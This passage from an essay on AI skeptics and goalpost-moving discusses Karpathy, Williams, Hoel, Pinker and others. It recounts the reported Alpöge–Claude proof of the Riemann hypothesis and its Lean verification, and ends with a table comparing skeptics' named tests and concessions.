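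Karpathy's reversal on existing agents in December 2025 was about coding. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives one of his examples, a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in English, a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier. He still thought agents needed human direction, judgment and taste. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him later telling people they had to look again "as of December".

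He didn't revise the other items on his list, and he doesn't seem to have withdrawn his ten-year estimate. It would be reasonable for him to shorten it somewhat, because one of his reasons for it was that agents couldn't be trusted with work, and in the field he knows best that changed within two months.

Other skeptics had meanwhile taken Karpathy's phrase as more pessimistic than he meant it. He had called the problems with agents surmountable, and he was using agents every day. But in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport reports Marcus's opinion that language models would never deliver the promised agents, and says that Karpathy "implicitly agreed".

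Karpathy made the clearest early claim about ability in this group. In a 2012 blog post he used a photograph in which Barack Obama secretly presses his foot on a scale while a colleague weighs himself. A computer would need to understand mirrors, weight and embarrassment to see why people in the picture are laughing, and Karpathy concluded that AI was very far from this. In March 2023 he reported that GPT-4 had solved the example, which undercut his earlier claim, but he worried that his post was in the training data, which is the best reason to doubt the result. His argument did move from ability towards reliability.

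### Williams and responsible skepticism

In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams described this position as a recognisable school, which he calls responsible skepticism. He says people who expect superintelligence soon believe that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that the result will quickly surpass the best people at nearly everything, and that the world will change radically shortly afterwards. Responsible skeptics accept the direction of these claims but expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be patchier and less powerful, and economic change to be more gradual. Williams puts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker in this group, and links to Patel's interview with Erdil and Besiroglu as another example.

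One of his reasons is that predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history is an extraordinary claim, and extraordinary things rarely happen. That justifies starting with a low probability, but not refusing to revise it. He concedes that none of the skeptical arguments he knows is decisive, so skeptics must accept that their opponents may be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Toner's comparison supports this, since even a median forecast in the 2040s is close enough to prepare for.

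Responsible skeptics have a better record on capabilities than earlier skeptics, partly because Williams's definition of the group excludes people whose claims about ability failed. It leaves out anyone who dismisses current systems as stochastic parrots, says that AI can't do what it plainly can, or confidently predicts that deep learning will hit a wall. He links to "Stochastic Parrots", Chomsky's essay and Marcus's Nautilus essay for these positions.

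A dispute about speed can still be settled if someone gives a date. Narayanan and Kapoor give a timescale of decades, Erdil's curve has to bend within a few years to stay plausible, and Karpathy's ten-year estimate runs to 2035. Patel's forecast about tax returns can be checked first, at the end of 2028.

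## Are skeptics moving the goalposts?

Many of the skeptics in the previous sections changed their claims after a machine did something they had doubted it could do. Their opponents call this moving the goalposts. Some skeptics reply that they were only discovering which tests were bad, and that AI companies move the goalposts too, by loosening the definition of AGI. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many people on both sides had already said what they thought AI could do in mathematics, so their claims can be checked against this event.

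### The AI effect

The accusation is much older than language models. In 2004 the historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an "odd paradox" that once a machine can do something, people stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect. A saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but most people now think of them as ordinary software. Brooks himself complained in 2002 that people call a system "just computation" once they understand it.

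Chess is the classic case. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Critics called this brute force, and they had a point, since Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. But anyone who had shared Hofstadter's guess still had to admit that world-class chess doesn't require general intelligence.

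When a machine passes a test, either it has the ability or the test never measured it. Trying the machine on related tasks helps to tell which. Deep Blue could do no related tasks, while GPT-4 could sit an economics exam, write code and explain a joke. Either way, the person who proposed the test has learned something and can say so.

### Erik Hoel's case against the critics

In *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2022), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel accused Marcus and others of moving the goalposts. He argued that they had changed what "intelligent" means, so that a machine now has to match people's results and also reason the way people do. Neuroscience has no good theory of how people reason, so in Hoel's view no machine could meet this standard.

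His best evidence is a 2012 New Yorker article in which Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked ways of representing causal relationships and had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". Ten years later, Google's Minerva raised the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 7% to over 50%. Marcus acknowledged this as measurable progress on a benchmark but played down its importance. Alexander had described this cycle, in which passing one test leads to a harder one.

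Hoel is right that the 2012 description no longer fits. He is less convincing about reliability. He accepts that unreliability is a concern for self-driving cars, but calls it a category error to fixate on it for models like GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, which can produce ten answers or pictures in seconds, some of them very good. Producing many outputs helps only when a person can quickly pick out a good one, which is hard with a tax return.

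### What the skeptics can reply

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended Marcus and Davis in a 2022 letter that Aaronson published on his blog. He separated the issue of whether people use language the way GPT-3 does from whether bigger models will lead to humanlike AI. He saw the trick questions as experiments on the first issue, and thought it made no sense for science to fix a single benchmark in advance. His other evidence included the fact that GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, or 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years.

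This is a good answer to Hoel, because anyone studying the human mind has to ask whether a machine works like one. It doesn't protect a forecast from contrary evidence, however. Pinker wrote that even if later models avoided the old blunders, this wouldn't show that they were approaching AGI. But if a failure is evidence for the skeptic's view, a pass must be evidence against it. Suppose a model with no grasp of the world would fail a set of questions 90% of the time, and one with some grasp would fail half the time. A failure then favours the skeptic by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and a pass favours his opponent by a factor of 5 (0.5/0.1).

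Pinker conceded that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do. Aaronson introduced the letter in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* (2022) by writing that Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter had been more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander had been more struck by its abilities.

A skeptic's case is stronger if they call a test a poor proxy for AGI before an AI passes it. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark. AI reached gold level two years later, and Sanderson was right that this would not make it AGI.

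Skeptics can also fairly reply that the solution was in the AI's training data, if somebody checks this. In late 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and written the proof in Lean. According to 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, said that the solution was fairly short and easy and might have been in the training data.

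A skeptic also doesn't have to answer for a test that someone else proposed. Marcus never claimed that chess required general intelligence, and Chollet never said that a text-trained model couldn't know what happens to an object on a moving table. People who cite the AI effect treat all skeptics as one person who keeps changing his mind.

### Do companies lower the bar?

Skeptics make the opposite accusation against AI companies. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Hassabis about a conversation in which Altman called AGI underdefined and wished everyone could agree that we had "whooshed by" it and were moving towards superintelligence. Hassabis replied "absolutely not" and said AGI shouldn't become a marketing term.

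Altman's remark was reported second-hand, and he was expressing a wish about vocabulary. But OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and no system did that in 2025. Declaring that AGI has been reached would therefore replace OpenAI's own test with an easier one, and critics also fault skeptics for changing the test.

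Marcus noted that Hassabis had changed his own dates. In January Hassabis estimated five to ten years, and a few months later he said 2030, plus or minus a year. The two ranges overlap only at 2031. His January definition also required physical skill, and he said robotics was still far behind. His later remark, as Marcus quotes it, included neither a definition nor a reason for the change. Hassabis may have seen good evidence inside Google DeepMind, or he may have had an easier milestone in mind, and outsiders can't tell which.

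Marcus has raised his standard for AI. The bet he offered Musk in 2022 required AI to pass three of five tests, but in 2026 he endorsed Hassabis's January definition, which requires an achievement like general relativity. This isn't goalpost-moving yet, because no judge has ruled that AI has passed three of the five, and a bet needs tests that a judge can score. If AI passes three before 2030, Marcus should acknowledge it even if AI has achieved nothing comparable to general relativity.

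### What Alpöge and Claude proved

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the exact count to the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. A zero with real part β can make the standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* wrong by roughly $x^{\beta}$, so if the hypothesis is true, the error is at most roughly the square root of *x*. For a million, the hypothesis implies an error of at most about 550, and the actual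 error is about 130.

The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. It doesn't cover the wider families of such functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The work took about six weeks. On October 6 OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out that the chain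 had to have length $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum of length *X*.

### How Lean checked it

Alpöge published no ordinary paper on November 20, only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the nonprofit that develops Lean and the group behind Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* lists four things they checked:

1. The formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis.
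2. The code compiles. Dozens of people repeated this, and found no errors in its 175,187 modules.
3. The theorem Alpöge proved is that same statement, and not an easier one with a similar name. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Each step follows from the axioms. A small program called the kernel checks this.

Steps 1 and 3 matter because a computer will certify a valid proof even if it proves the wrong theorem. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* notes that people had recently found such problems in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

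The kernel could have a bug, so the checkers also ran the proof through separate programs written by other people, at least one in a different programming language. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the possibility that the author added the desired result as an assumption.

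### What is still in dispute

Few mathematicians now doubt that the result is true, but they disagree about how valuable it is while nobody understands it. Alpöge admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He said a machine-written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then apologised for what International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) calls a joke about that figure. In complaints collected by The Algorithmic Bridge, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof its author didn't fully understand, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all.

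Some of the credit may also belong to Alpöge, who chose the approach. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared him to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge's role matters for the Marcus–Brundage bet because its discovery task allows little or no human help.

The problem is still officially open. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December its president, Martin Bridson, hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, and said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

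### What people had said about AI and mathematics

Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal and uses AI in his own research, had made the clearest forecast. He said in October that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050. In March he had told Patel that it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas, so Tao may have been right about what a proof needed but wrong about who could produce it and when. Afterwards he acknowledged the progress but said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Months before the proof, he had given new ideas as a reason for valuing such problems, so he didn't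 invent this complaint to explain the proof away.

Other forecasts were just as far off. thezvi reports that Metaculus's forecast for a proof was 2035 a week earlier, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Even Anthropic had said in August that it didn't expect Claude's techniques at the time to prove the hypothesis, according to Sözcü's *Türk matematikçi 167 yıllık soruyu çözdü*.

Part of the surprise may have been that the Riemann hypothesis was closer to a solution than nearly everyone thought. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof that took a completely different route, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad, his former supervisor, found it credible, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* If Masullo's proof holds up, the AI proof is somewhat weaker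 evidence of what AI can do.

Marcus accepted the result within two days, in a November 22 post whose title begins "Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis". In the spring he had endorsed a definition of AGI that required a system to come up with a conjecture as well as solve one, so he wasn't adding a requirement in November. But his 2022 argument that deep learning struggles even with arithmetic looks much worse.

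In a post reproduced by NDTV, LeCun responded to Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived. He repeated his comparison with learning to drive and added that no robot comes close to an untrained eight-year-old. This is consistent with his earlier view that AI could win at the Olympiad and still not clear a table. But in 2023 he also wrote that language models had very limited reasoning abilities, and that more size and data wouldn't fix this. Claude's part in the proof, which he didn't mention, is strong evidence against the first claim. He could defend the second by pointing out that developers now do much more than add size and data.

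The Algorithmic Bridge argued in August that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't make one Riemann", because Riemann had to think of the hypothesis first. Its author expected to need this argument in perhaps 100 months but needed it after about 100 days. Because he wrote it beforehand, people can hold him to it if an AI poses a problem that keeps mathematicians busy for decades.

Believers also have to say what the proof shows. Yudkowsky says people had long named this result as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI, and he expects the same methods to work on anything that can be tested. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Alexandr Wang of Meta says other fields are missing context and know-how rather than intelligence. Responsible skeptics think those will take years to supply. Reasoning models were already strongest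 at tasks where a computer can check every step, so the proof is weaker evidence about work that nobody can check this way.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the four questions to the cases in the earlier sections, and to Tao.

| Case | Test named in advance | Passed? | Evidence conceded? | Claim replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3 | None for later models | Yes, by GPT-4 | Yes, that models improved | Harder questions, same main claim |
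| Marcus, AGI by 2029 | Three of five tasks | No ruling | Not due | Stricter definition endorsed in 2026 |
| Caplan | As on five of six exams | Probably, but not due until 2029 | Yes | Now argues that economic effects will be slow |
| Vitor | Three of five pictures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | List of milestones by 2026 | Yes | Yes, and paid early | No |
| Christiano | Olympiad gold, at 8% | Yes | Yes, with the size of the update set beforehand | No |
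| Bender and Koller | Arithmetic, bear attack, Java | Arithmetic yes, the others disputed | Partly, on Java | Falls back on the definition of meaning |
| Chomsky | One sentence, with "may well" | Yes, in readers' trials | None reported | None reported |
| LeCun | Object on a moving table | Yes | No | Dishwashers and driving |
| Chollet | ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | Yes, and shortened his dates | New versions, begun before the pass |
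| Hinton and Bengio | None published | Not applicable | Yes | Dates shortened |
| Hofstadter | Nonsense questions | Yes, when told to flag nonsense | Yes, to later models | Gave up his objection |
| Cotra | Published inputs to a model | One input was badly wrong | Yes | Openly lowered the milestone |
| Survey panels | Dated forecasts | Often early | Partly, in later rounds | No |
| Brooks | Dated predictions | Mostly not | Partly | Relaxed his rule on remote helpers for one prediction only |
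| Narayanan and Kapoor | No sudden impacts | No | Not due | Added a broader forecast |
| Erdil | Date for automating remote work | No | Shortened it anyway | No |
| Patel | Taxes by 2028 | Not yet due | Not due | No |
| Karpathy | 2012 photograph; agents that work | Yes; yes for coding | Yes | Ten-year estimate not withdrawn |
| Tao | Riemann hypothesis, maybe 2050 | Yes | Yes | Stresses understanding, as before |

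LeCun's table example is the clearest case of goalpost-moving, because he switched to other tasks without mentioning that models had passed that one. Bender and Koller come close to moving the goalposts on arithmetic, but they had defined meaning that way from the start. Brooks's uneven rule about remote helpers is a smaller example.

Everyone who had staked money or published a probability on a test that AI then passed accepted the result. The people who conceded nothing had made their claims in essays, interviews or academic papers. A bet makes it embarrassing to deny the result, but people willing to bet may also be readier to admit mistakes, so we can't conclude from the table that betting made them more honest.

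The accusation fits skeptics as a group better than it fits individual skeptics. AI passed seven of the tests in the table, from Marcus's cookies to Chollet's first puzzles, within about five years of their being proposed, and all seven took place on a screen. That is reason to doubt that a new claim that AI can't do some short, on-screen task will hold up for long, even if the person making it has never been wrong before. How much to doubt it is less clear, because critics of the skeptics remember and repeat the claims that failed.
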